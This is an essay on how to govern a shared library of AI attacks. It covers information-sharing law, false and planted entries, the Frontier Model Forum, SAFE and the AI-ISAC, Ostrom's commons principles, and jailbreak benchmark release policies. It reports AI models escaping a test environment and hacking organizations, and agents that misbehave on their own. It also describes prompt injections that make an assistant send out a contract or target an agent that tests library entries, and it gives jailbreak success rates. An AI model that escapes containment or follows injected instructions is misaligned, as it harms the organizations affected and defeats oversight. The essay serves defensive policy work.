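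It is also unclear how much of an AI attack library the Act covers. Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance told Roll Call that the Act's definitions could arguably cover much of what AI requires, but he would like Congress to add newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. A prompt injection that makes an AI assistant send out a contract is close to an ordinary computer intrusion. A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to write a fraudulent letter fits less easily, because the user violates the developer's rules but doesn't break into a computer system.

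Companies also can't count on the Act remaining in force. Congress set it to expire after ten years and has since renewed it only for short periods.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | The Act expired |
| Late 2025 | Congress extended it to January 30, 2026 |
| January 30, 2026 | It expired again |
| February 3, 2026 | President Trump signed an extension to September 30 |
| September 2026 | A stopgap funding bill moved the expiry to December 11 |
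| December 8, 2026 | House lawmakers released a funding bill with another extension |

The dates up to February come from Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* and Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026) reported the September extension in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*. Matishak (2026) reported in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* that the December bill would fund the government through March 19.

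The February extension applied retroactively from the first expiry, as Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* notes. That helped companies that had kept sharing during the gaps, but a lawyer advising a company in October 2025 couldn't have known that Congress would make the extension retroactive.

Members of both parties and the Trump administration support long-term renewal. Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the responsible Senate committee, has blocked it because he wants an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Democrats take control of the Senate in 2027, and Matishak expects Maggie Hassan to lead the committee. She has co-sponsored a ten-year extension, so renewal is probably more likely next year.

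A second protection was already lost in March 2025, when DHS ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). CIPAC let companies and federal agencies discuss threats without the open meetings and public records that federal law normally requires of advisory committees. Its replacement, ANCHOR-CI, does not have settled liability protection, so a company's lawyers may advise it to listen at meetings and say little.

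### Whether legal protection changes behavior

Industry groups are convinced that protection against lawsuits makes companies share more. In November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* that a coalition of 35 had asked Congress to extend the protections. Infrastructure operators' associations want another ten years and cite AI threats as a reason for urgency (Geller, *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*, 2026). Experts consulted by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, also favor long-term renewal (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). However, companies benefit from this protection whether or not it makes them share more.

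Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing, though he thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged organizations from starting to share or sharing more. His account is more useful because he runs an exchange and could have claimed that the lapses had damaged it.

This is one person's impression, but it is plausible. Companies that have exchanged data for years have contracts, habits and contacts at other firms. A company considering its first contribution has none of these, and its lawyers can easily tell it to wait. Since most potential contributors to an AI attack library would be sharing such information for the first time, legal uncertainty could hurt the library more than it has hurt the Cyber Threat Alliance.

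Legal protection also can't remove the other reasons organizations stay silent, such as the staff time a report takes or the fear of losing customers.

### False and planted entries

Readers can trust a shared record too much as well as too little. In an experiment it reported in 2010, the antivirus company Kaspersky made 20 harmless files and deliberately labeled ten of them as malicious. It then submitted all 20 to VirusTotal, a file-scanning service where other companies could see the labels. Within ten days, as many as 14 other antivirus products were flagging the ten files. Some may have done so because their own rules were overcautious, but copying evidently explained part of the result. A reader who saw 14 products agree would have thought the evidence was overwhelming, even though much of it came from a single false label.

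An attack library could spread errors in the same way. If one entry wrongly reports that a harmless phrase hijacks assistants, several filter developers might train on it, and the hospital would find that three different filters block the same ordinary emails. An attacker might also deliberately submit common business phrases as attacks to make filters so annoying that customers turn them off, and a vendor might exaggerate a weakness in a competitor's product.

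Entries in AI attack libraries pose a further danger because software may read them. If the hospital has an agent test every new entry overnight, an attacker could plant an entry with an injection aimed at that agent, or a runnable test that contains malicious code. The agent should treat everything in the library as untrusted and work in an isolated system, with dummy accounts and no access to patients' records.

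Most bad entries probably come from people who hope for a reward or don't know better. Such entries can create a lot of work, as they did for curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data. Its maintainers paid for reports of security flaws and began to receive many AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist. In 2025, only about one report in twenty was genuine. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, said that a report typically took three or four people half an hour or more each. At the low end of that estimate, the team would spend about 30 person-hours reading reports for every real flaw. Stenberg ended the payments in January 2026.

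Banning machine-written reports would have been a poor solution. In September 2025, a researcher using AI tools sent curl a long list of possible problems, and the maintainers fixed about 50 of them. This list was useful because somebody competent had checked the results before submitting them. As models improve, more of their reports will be correct, but correct reports can also overload a small team of reviewers.

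### Ways of checking an entry

Let g be the share of submissions that are genuine, a the chance that reviewers accept a genuine one, and b the chance that they accept a false one. The share of published entries that are genuine is then

g·a / (g·a + (1 − g)·b)

Suppose reviewers accept 90% of genuine submissions and 10% of false ones. If half of all submissions are genuine, 90% of published entries will be genuine. If only 5% are genuine, as is the case at curl, the figure falls to 32%, and readers would be right to ignore the library. Reviewers who accepted only 1% of false submissions would raise the 32% to 83%.

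Reproducing submitted attacks is the best way to get b that low. An attack library can send a submitted prompt to the model named in the entry several times and record how often it works, whereas curl's maintainers had to read code to find out whether a reported flaw existed. Most false submissions would fail this test without taking up a reviewer's time. Someone should still read a sample of the successes, because automated judges make mistakes.

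Rerunning the same test on new models keeps entries current. If the library publishes the date and version, the hospital can see whether a result is two weeks or two years old. Ordinary vulnerability records have recently begun to offer less help of this kind. Daniel told Roll Call that NIST now adds context to only some software flaws, and he attributed this to cuts in staff and money.

Reviewers can't check every report by reproducing the attack. A library can't rerun an attack on a company's private assistant. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes the security consultant Jacob Krell as saying that agents' failures often vary from one run to the next and leave no signature to match. For an incident, reviewers have to rely on provenance, a record of where the report came from and what has happened to it since. They can ask for logs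 and check whether the supplier's page contained the text.

An editor who knows the contributor's identity can do this without revealing it. The library could also publish each contributor's reports under a permanent pseudonym, so readers can see which contributors' reports have proved accurate. Planting a false entry would then take more work, because an attacker would first have to submit several good ones. But a series of reports under one pseudonym may reveal who the contributor is.

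Provenance also affects how a library should treat duplicates. If two companies independently report the same injection, the second report adds no new attack text but is good evidence that the first was true and that attackers are using the method. The library should store the text once and count the independent reports. Without provenance, it could mistake copies for confirmations, as the antivirus companies did.

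### Three arrangements for AI

Several groups have tried to design exchanges for AI threat information that members will trust. The three below differ mainly in how many organizations they admit and how much they intend to publish.

| | Frontier Model Forum agreement | AI-ISAC | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | Six large AI developers | Planned for US critical infrastructure | Draft invites developers, users, cloud and tool providers, and researchers |
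| **What they share** | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Threats to AI security | Incidents and near misses |
| **Secrecy** | Confidential, for listed safety uses | Not settled | Confidential reports, with some public findings |
| **Deadlines** | None; sharing is continuous | Not settled | 4 business days, 30 days and 90 days |
| **Status** | In use since 2025 | Planned | Draft open for comment |

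#### The Frontier Model Forum

The Forum's six members (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share three kinds of information: flaws in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as details of who is trying to break in; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons.

The agreement addresses contributors' fears by restricting how recipients may use what they receive. A developer that receives a jailbreak may use it to improve a filter, test its own models or create training examples that fix the vulnerability. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine categories of permitted use, all related to safety or security. It designed the legal and technical arrangements to protect members' intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. The narrow scope also helps recipients, because the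 Forum can bring together the teams that work on each problem and spare them reports they can't use.

The Frontier Model Forum reports in its February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, that members have shared whole repositories of jailbreaks. So direct competitors will exchange even working attack text if the group is small and the rules are strict. The Forum also reports that the exchange has led to "concrete safety and security improvements". It gives no figures and no examples that outsiders could check, so they cannot tell whether all six members contribute or one or two supply most of the material.

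The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, beginning with other frontier AI companies, so a hospital is unlikely to be among the early recipients. It also wants to distribute tools that it considers too sensitive to publish.

Even this group wants more legal certainty. Chris Meserole, its executive director, told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that companies need clear guidance on what security information they may share under antitrust and export control law. He also asked when the public could obtain information that a company volunteers to an agency (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

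#### The AI-ISAC

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC, led by DHS, to spread information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. That would include hospitals, which the Forum's agreement leaves out. But the center is still planned, and its value to contributors would depend on confidentiality and liability rules that nobody has settled.

In July 2026 the administration set up a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share vulnerabilities found by advanced AI systems (Reuters, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, Claims Journal, 2026). These are mainly flaws in ordinary software, whereas an attack library records flaws in AI. CISA, which runs the government's existing exchange, has been absent from public discussion of the White House's AI task force. Experts told Geller that the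 task force could have trouble working with infrastructure operators without CISA (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026).

Hersman and Meserole also disagree over whether to build new institutions. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argues for an AI threat fusion center. Meserole would rather add AI to existing channels, because building on established relationships is faster. He runs one of those channels, but Daniel's experience supports him, since relationships in the Cyber Threat Alliance survived a year of legal uncertainty.

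#### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

SAFE came out of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organizations. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other members wrote the draft, which the Linux Foundation opened for comment on August 4 in *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). Weeks earlier, OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and hacked several organizations, including Hugging Face. SAFE would therefore cover agents that misbehave on their own as well as agents that an attacker has hijacked.

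According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), if the purchasing company joined, it would have to tell the other party to the contract about an incident immediately. It would have 72 hours to notify customers of a credible exposure of their data and four business days to send SAFE a confidential report. Preliminary findings would become public within 30 days, where security, legal and investigative constraints allowed, and an update on repairs would follow within 90 days. The company would also have to keep detailed records of the incident.

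These deadlines would give readers fresher information than many threat feeds do, and the month before publication leaves time for repairs. But four business days is little time to work out why an agent did something. The Frontier Model Forum warns in general terms that deadlines produce unreliable reports if they require conclusions before the analysis is finished. SAFE could reduce that problem by labeling early reports as provisional and correcting them later.

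The draft's requirement to keep records creates a conflict between the two kinds of trust, because detailed logs are the best evidence that a report is true and also the best evidence for anyone suing the company. TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity* quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights" and concludes that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the logs. Companies might respond by joining but interpreting "incident" as narrowly as they can.

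The Linux Foundation cites NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as a model for SAFE, but NASA's system gives contributors more protection. Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* how he misheard an instruction, entered restricted airspace and reported himself to NASA. NASA has no power to punish pilots and no commercial interest in the outcome. It protected his identity, and filing promptly gave him limited immunity for an accidental violation. SAFE has no equivalent of NASA and can't grant immunity. In a comment on the article, Justin Philip Flores doubts that lawmakers would grant AI companies immunity. He also points out that air traffic controllers can see a plane that nobody reports, while outsiders usually can't see what happens inside an AI company.

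Near misses avoid some of these difficulties. If the assistant tries to send the contract and a filter stops it, no one has suffered a loss to sue over, and the company can present the report as a success. Krell expects near misses to be the most valuable part of SAFE, because an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news. But there could be very many of them, and a library that accepted every blocked email would soon lack context, as AIS does. The library could ask for a full report only when the attempt used a new method or got past at least one defense.

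SAFE's biggest weakness for now is its membership. OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the alliance, as Cybersecurity Dive noted in August, and Google was also missing when the alliance began (Cawley, 2026, *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance*). The alliance's website still presents SAFE as a request for comments (Open Secure AI Alliance, *AI security has to be built in the open*), so there are no reports yet to show whether companies would meet the deadlines.

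### Candor in small groups, and who is left out

The Forum's members already share with the candor that SAFE hopes for, but they are a smaller group than SAFE would reach. That narrow membership matters less when the developer of a hosted model can make the repair. The hospital then benefits from a report it never sees, and an exchange among six developers may do nearly as much good as a public entry while helping attackers less.

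If the hospital has to make the repair itself, the closed group helps much less, because only developers receive the warning. Organizations in this position are often small, with few staff who could discover the problem themselves.

Closed groups also lose information. Independent researchers and contestants find many of the attacks, but a researcher who isn't a member can't add to the Forum's collection or test its claims. In CircleID, Accascina raises a similar concern about SAFE's pilot phase, expecting that the founding members will decide what counts as an incident before organizations from other countries join, and that those definitions will be hard to change afterwards.

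He proposes keeping reports confidential and publishing the lessons by default, with narrow, time-limited exceptions. In the purchasing company's case, SAFE's staff would see the logs and the contract, while the public would see a technique entry and the recommended setting. Defenders can make many lasting repairs from a technique entry alone, so the hospital would lose little by not seeing the rest.

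This works only if the public version is specific enough to act on. A company that fears embarrassment will ask for vague wording, and an editor who depends on that company for future reports has a reason to agree. Accascina would let the company correct errors and point out concrete dangers, but not decide alone whether publication is safe. Some contributors would probably leave under that rule. A library could keep more of them by never publishing names, while still refusing to withhold a technique just because it makes a product look bad.

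## Who may contribute, who may read and who decides

The library's members must agree on who has the final say. Otherwise, an editor can't refuse to hide a technique that embarrasses one of them. Communities that share a fishery or an irrigation canal need similar agreements, and some have kept theirs working for generations. The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied what the communities that succeeded had in common.

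### Ostrom's eight principles

Until the 1980s, many scholars presumed that the users of a forest or fishery couldn't organize to protect it, and recommended handing it to a government or a private owner. As Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás recount in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010), researchers at Indiana University collected case studies of communities that had managed on their own. The ones that lasted had general features in common, rather than specific rules such as a particular length of fishing season. Ostrom set out eight of these features in *Governing the Commons* (1990). The examples below are invented.

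| Principle | In a fishery | In an attack library |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | Everyone knows who may fish, and where | Rules say who may submit and what counts as an attack, but anyone may read |
| 2. Rules that suit local conditions, with costs in proportion to benefits | Boats that catch more do more harbor repairs | Riskier entries get more review, and frequent contributors retest more old entries |
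| 3. Those affected can help change the rules | Fishers vote on the season | Contributors and users vote on the release rules |
| 4. Monitors who answer to the users | Fishers inspect one another's nets | Users can inspect the editors' decisions |
| 5. Penalties that start small and grow | A warning, then a fine, then a ban | Extra checks, then suspension |
| 6. Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | A village meeting | An appeal for rejected contributors and for companies that dispute an entry |
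| 7. Governments accept the community's right to organize | The state recognizes local rules | The law lets researchers test and companies share |
| 8. Small groups within larger ones | Villages run their bays, and a federation runs the coast | Hospitals and banks review their own incidents but use common identifiers |

Cox and colleagues reviewed the research that had tested these principles and scored 91 studies from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive). The average was 3.73, but the nine purely theoretical studies averaged only 2.33. Much of the criticism therefore came from people without field evidence.

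They also recorded, for 77 cases, whether each principle was present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully. They counted a case as supporting a principle if the principle and success were both present or both absent. Every principle had at least twice as many supporting cases as opposing ones. The statistical evidence was weakest for the eighth principle.

These are associations, and many of the cases lacked information on some principles. A prosperous fishery may be better able to pay for inspectors. The communities also lived near the resource and could often see who was breaking the rules, whereas the users of an attack library may never meet.

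Charlotte Hess and Ostrom extended this approach to knowledge in *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons* (2007). Readers can't use knowledge up, so the main dangers are neglect and misuse. An attack library faces both, since its entries go out of date and criminals can read them.

### Rules for contributors and maintainers

Too many submissions, however, can use up reviewers' time. Poireault (2026) reports in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* that messages to the security inbox of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption tool, rose from about nine reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70. In May 2026, Linus Torvalds called the Linux kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools were reporting the same flaws. A library therefore needs to limit submissions even if most of them are correct.

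MLCommons is building such limits for AILuminate, its safety benchmark. Paid suppliers wrote the first 24,000 prompts. MLCommons (2026) now wants prompts from its staff, volunteers from member organizations, hired specialists and members of the public who have proved their identity. Each contributor will have to pass documented qualification steps, and each prompt will have a record of who wrote it, when and how, and why the editors included it. MLCommons compares this to Wikimedia, where contributors earn higher levels of trust. The system is unfinished, so nobody can yet say whether the public's prompts will be as good as the suppliers'.

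An attack library could copy most of this. A contributor with several accurate entries could skip some checks, and one who submits false entries could lose that privilege and then the right to submit. The library could also ask contributors to retest an old entry for every new one they submit. People who want credit for discoveries would then also do some of the retesting that companies otherwise neglect.

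Monitoring the collection itself also carries over. MLCommons plans to replace prompts when measurements show that they no longer separate safe systems from unsafe ones. It will draw on item response theory, which the makers of school and medical exams use. In a common version of the theory, the chance that a system responds safely to a prompt is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the system's overall safety, b is the prompt's difficulty, and a is how sharply the prompt separates systems. Take a prompt with a = 1 and b = 0. Systems with θ = 0 and θ = 2 respond safely 50% and 88% of the time, so the prompt separates them well. Once developers have raised those systems to θ = 4 and θ = 6, the figures are 98.2% and 99.8%, and the prompt is nearly useless for comparing them. A library could still keep it as a regression test.

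### What to do about readers

Ostrom's first principle, that a shared resource needs clear limits on who may use it, conflicts with openness. Restricting who may read the library makes it a club good, available only to members. Without that restriction, the maintainers can count downloads but can't see what anyone does with the file.

Penalties fail for a similar reason. Suppose a reader would gain G by misusing an entry, has a chance q of getting caught, and would then lose future access worth V. The threat of exclusion deters that reader only if

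q × V > G

In an open library V is zero, because a banned reader can open the page from another address or get a copy from a friend. In a members-only exchange V may be large, which helps explain why companies that want to keep receiving reports keep them confidential. The threat of expulsion won't deter a criminal who expects to gain more from one theft than from years of membership.

Three measures can partly replace monitoring and punishing readers. The most important is reviewing entries before release, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

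A second option is to watch for the attacks. A developer that hosts a model can search incoming prompts for text published in the library, warn the account holder and then close the account. These penalties are graduated, but the developer, not the library, imposes them. They don't reach people who run a downloaded model or who reword an attack enough to escape the search.

If only approved readers receive the text, maintainers can also mark each copy so they can tell whose was leaked. Two harmless variants of each of seven entries give 2⁷ = 128 combinations, enough to give each of 100 readers a different set. The method fails if a reader leaks a single entry or rewrites the text, and two readers who compare copies can find the marks.

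### Five release rules

The library's maintainers have to choose how much to publish, when and to whom, and they can follow different rules for different entries. Existing collections already do this. AILuminate has a public practice set and a secret official one, and SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, restricts access to its dataset, as Maple and colleagues note.

| Release rule | Defenders | Attackers | Reproducibility | Small organizations | Example |
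|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text for everyone | Can test and train filters at once | Can copy at once | Anyone can repeat a test | Get equal access but may repair late | JailbreakBench |
| Techniques for everyone, text withheld | Can repair, but must write their own tests | Must find wording that works | Nobody outside can repeat the exact test | Can follow the advice without knowing how to attack | ATLAS |
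| Text after a delay | Some repair early; others later get regression tests | Get the text when fewer targets remain | Full, but late | Depend on their supplier in the meantime | JailbreakBench's first release, which AI companies saw early |
| Text for approved users | Approved users can test and train | Need a leak or a false identity | Approved researchers can repeat a test | May lack the staff or credentials to apply | SORRY-Bench |
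| Secret set that only the maintainer runs | Get scores that are hard to game, but little detail | Learn little | Outsiders must trust an auditor | Can compare products but not test their own setup | AILuminate's official set |

Withholding text works less well if the description is detailed. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) turns published papers on jailbreaks into attacks that anyone with the code can run, and its impact statement acknowledges that this may make misuse easier.

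Delaying publication helps only if the researcher can reach someone who will fix the problem in the meantime. No single waiting period suits every product, because organizations fix some vendors' software within weeks but take years to fix software from others. If the library waits until everyone has made the fix, one slow vendor can block publication forever. A fixed publication date, which the editors may extend once if they publicly explain why, would limit the delay.

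The approval process for readers is the hardest part to design fairly. A library could quickly approve a university laboratory or a large security company, but two IT staff at a small hospital may have no publications and no time to apply. A sector body such as an ISAC (Information Sharing and Analysis Center) could apply on behalf of all its members, which fits Ostrom's eighth principle, that large commons should be governed in nested layers. But this would give hundreds more people access to the text, and any of them might leak it.

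The maintainer of a secret prompt set needs the cooperation of the companies it tests. Thousands of harmful prompts would normally trigger a developer's abuse detection, so MLCommons makes agreements with developers that authorize the tests. Testing sends the secret prompts to the developer's servers, and MLCommons has to trust the developer not to keep them for training.

### Why MLCommons withholds its attacks

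MLCommons avoided this problem in its Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, released in October 2026, by testing only models whose weights are public. This let it control what happened to the prompts, and it didn't have to worry about terms of service that forbid attacks. Maple and colleagues chose eight popular models based on recent downloads, with at most one per company in each of two size classes.

The prompts came from AILuminate's practice set. The team tried about 12,000 of them on 12 models and kept those that at least two models had answered unsafely. They then favored prompts that most models had handled safely, because a jailbreak's effect shows only when the model would otherwise respond safely. Two reviewers picked 24 short, clear prompts for each of 11 kinds of harm, 264 in total. Each system received every prompt both as written and disguised with known jailbreaks. The team used 12 jailbreaks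 but dropped one from the results because the automated judge couldn't handle it properly.

Under attack, the average rate of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Safety fell by about 21 percentage points for the three systems in the smaller size class. Three of the five larger systems, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, were safer under attack than at baseline. Role-play and template attacks drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, while attacks that encoded the request or altered it slightly did so less than 15% of the time.

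The rise was largest for the requests that models normally refuse most reliably. For violent crime, unsafe responses rose from 1.56% to 16.67%. The first figure is only three responses out of 192, since 24 prompts went to each of eight systems. For sexual content, which had the highest baseline, the rate fell from 20.31% to 17.67%.

The judge's mistakes make all these figures uncertain. When the team compared its verdicts with human labels on a separate set of responses, it had missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. It must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of safe responses on the benchmark, because otherwise it would have called at least 37.9% of all responses unsafe, twice the rate it reported under attack. The benchmark's many plain refusals were probably easier to judge. Readers therefore can't use the published error rates to correct the results.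 If the judge also wrongly flagged safe responses more often when prompts were disguised than when they were plain, some of the measured harm from the attacks isn't real.

MLCommons publishes its taxonomy of attacks and its results in summary, and keeps the rest for auditors.

| Published | Withheld | Main reason for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates for broad categories of attack | The particular attacks, the disguised prompts and the code | Misuse, and developers training to the test |
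| The judge's stages, scoring rules and error rates | The judge's models, instructions and thresholds | Developers could tune a model to please the judge |
| Each system's overall grade and its loss of safety under attack | Each system's results by kind of harm or attack | Too few prompts and too many judging errors |

With 24 baseline prompts per harm, the measured rate for a system that responds unsafely 10% of the time has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, before counting the judge's mistakes. A buyer could therefore reject a product over one or two responses.

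Maple and colleagues treat every release as irreversible and judge it by its worst realistic harm, rather than its most likely outcome. They ask how severe, widespread and reversible the harm could be, whether the content has a lawful use, whether attackers' main obstacle is a lack of information or of materials, and how skilled the likely attackers are. They don't expect ever to publish individual systems' results on weapons of mass harm. They expected to be just as strict about child sexual exploitation, but child-safety experts told them that such results would help organizations that respond to it. They now plan to publish those results once they can give margins of error.

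The worst-case test makes sense for instructions that could contribute to a catastrophe. If it were applied to every entry in a library, it would block text that hijacks a purchasing assistant, because a single theft could be very costly, even if publishing the text prevented many other thefts. The break-even calculation is a better guide for ordinary fraud because it weighs average harms.

MLCommons says that authorized auditors and trusted researchers may examine the full evidence under controlled conditions. The only audit it mentions is a member organization's review of how the team implemented the attacks. MLCommons decides whom to trust, and its members have an interest in the results. Researchers from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA are among the benchmark's authors, and two of the eight systems are Google's. Outsiders can't check whether anyone favored Google, though these ties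 don't show that anyone did. An auditor whom MLCommons neither chose nor paid would reassure outsiders more than another member would.

Withholding the text also protects less than it might seem to. The underlying requests are in a public practice set, so developers may have trained on them, which would make baseline safety look better than it is. The attacks come from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions. Withholding the text mainly hides MLCommons' selection from attackers. The team tried different versions of each attack and kept the ones that worked best, so seeing the selection could save an attacker a good deal of searching.

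### JailbreakBench's case for publishing

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) argue for open access in *JailbreakBench*. They write that many papers on jailbreaks can't be reproduced because researchers withhold the prompts, keep the code private or test commercial models that change. Public websites that collected prompts have gone offline. JailbreakBench therefore lets anyone download its prompts and the models' replies.

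It also makes contributing easy. A researcher runs three lines of code, then attaches the resulting files to a public form on GitHub. The maintainers may check submissions by hand and flag those with many false successes. They also flag any defense that refuses more than 90% of the harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would block every attack but be useless. Within two months of the first version, other researchers, including the Google team behind Gemini 1.5, were using the prompts and requests.

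Chao and colleagues give three reasons to think that publication does more good than harm. The code for most jailbreaks was already public, so attackers could generate the prompts themselves. Search engines could supply most of the information that the prompts extract. And developers can use the prompts to train models to resist jailbreaks better.

The first reason is sound for old attacks. But as Shevlane and Dafoe warn, every library could justify itself by pointing to the others, and a tested collection of prompts saves work even for people who have the code. The second doesn't apply to agents, because an injection that makes an assistant email a contract gives the attacker something no search engine has. Peng and colleagues' experiments with filters support the third well. Large developers could get the same benefit from a private exchange, but small filter makers and university researchers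 need a public copy.

In JailbreakBench's tests, a template from a popular jailbreak website worked on 90% of requests with Vicuna, an open-weight model, and on none with two GPT models. Chao and colleagues think OpenAI had probably blocked the template because it was so well known. But it also failed completely on Llama 2, so some models may have resisted it without a specific fix. A newer attack still worked on 78% of requests with GPT-4.

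Openness also lets outsiders find mistakes. JailbreakBench's judge is a public model, and anyone can rerun it on the 300 labeled examples that Chao and colleagues used to choose it. Nobody outside MLCommons' circle can similarly check the results for the three systems that became safer under attack. A researcher with the transcripts could look for the reason. MLCommons could allow this at little risk by releasing the disguised prompts for its milder categories after it replaces those prompts.

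The two projects also have different purposes. JailbreakBench helps researchers compare methods, which requires everyone to use the same text. MLCommons grades products for buyers and regulators, and companies have a strong incentive to train their models to score well. A library that serves both purposes needs a public set and a secret one.

### Who makes the decisions

Someone has to choose between these rules for each entry, and most of those who could do it have an interest in the outcome. A developer whose product looks bad will want to withhold the text, while a security vendor that sells a filter against the attack will want publicity. Under Ostrom's third principle, everyone affected would have a say, including the hospital, but the hospital has little time to take part.

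#### A single steward

MITRE makes the final decision on what enters ATLAS. This keeps names and identifiers consistent, and it can be quick, as when MITRE wrote up the hijacking of OpenClaw in three days. But a researcher whose proposal MITRE rejects can only publish it elsewhere, without the identifier that other companies' tools and reports use. Letting researchers appeal to reviewers outside MITRE would help.

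A steward can also lose its funding, as MITRE nearly did with the CVE register. A clear license that lets another organization copy and continue the library is an easy safeguard for the library. It also gives the steward a reason to keep contributors satisfied, because they can leave and take a copy of the collection with them.

#### A group led by vendors

Companies can set up a group quickly and pay for it themselves. Poireault lists five coalitions that companies and foundations announced within a few months in 2026 to deal with AI-discovered flaws in open-source software. One of them, IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell, aims to meet the needs of Red Hat's enterprise customers, according to one of its engineers. That is reasonable for a company, but a flaw that affects only other companies' customers may have to wait. A researcher who finds a flaw also has to work out which of the five coalitions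 to tell.

NVIDIA led another of the five, the Open Secure AI Alliance, which proposed SAFE. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, found it "a little troubling" that one company largely directed a body for securing AI. Other companies may hesitate to report their failures to a group that a competitor or supplier controls.

#### A foundation

The Stack reported that NVIDIA transferred the alliance to the Linux Foundation on September 2, about five weeks after its launch. The foundation had been a partner from the start and, according to Virtualization Review (2026), described its role as giving competitors neutral ground to work together. Vaughan-Nichols expects companies to contribute more readily now that the project doesn't look like NVIDIA's.

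The transfer didn't bring in the companies that had stayed out. Goodtech's *NVIDIA confie son alliance de sécurité IA à la Linux Foundation* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had declined to join, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the possible misuse of open-weight models. If that was the objection, a neutral host doesn't resolve it, because the alliance still promotes open models. Goodtech also reports that NVIDIA is buying Hugging Face, another member, which would give NVIDIA more influence over the alliance, whoever hosts it.

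Large companies can also gain influence through a foundation's rules. The Linux Foundation announced that when a company called OpenAssets became a premier member of another of the foundation's projects, the company's chief executive joined that project's governing board. If an attack library allocated seats this way, the companies whose products appear in its entries could vote on what to release, but the hospital couldn't.

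In March, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. These seven funders belong to five corporate groups, since Microsoft owns GitHub and Google DeepMind is part of Google. All five groups sell AI systems that an attack library would cover. If a library were funded this way, no single company could close it by leaving, but the funders would share an interest in keeping embarrassing entries out.

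#### Keeping money away from release decisions

ARC Prize, which runs secret tests of AI reasoning, has rules against conflicts of interest. No sponsor may see unpublished test data, however much it pays. Board members and staff must disclose any shares in, advisory roles with, or past or pending jobs at a company whose models they test. They must also stay out of decisions about testing that company's models or publishing the results. An independent academic panel reviews the methods and these rules.

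An attack library could adopt all of these rules. A company named in an entry would get notice, much as MLCommons gave developers 14 days' notice, and a chance to correct mistakes, but not a veto. Someone from an ISAC could represent hospitals and other small users on the panel. The panel could also set a date for reconsidering every withheld text, so that none stays withheld only because nobody reviewed it.

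These safeguards matter less for technique entries. Publishing them carries little risk, and users benefit from one consistent set of names, so a single steward like MITRE is probably the best choice. Decisions about working attack text are more contentious and harder to undo. A foundation with several funders and an independent panel seems better suited to making them, provided the panel can overrule the companies that pay for it.
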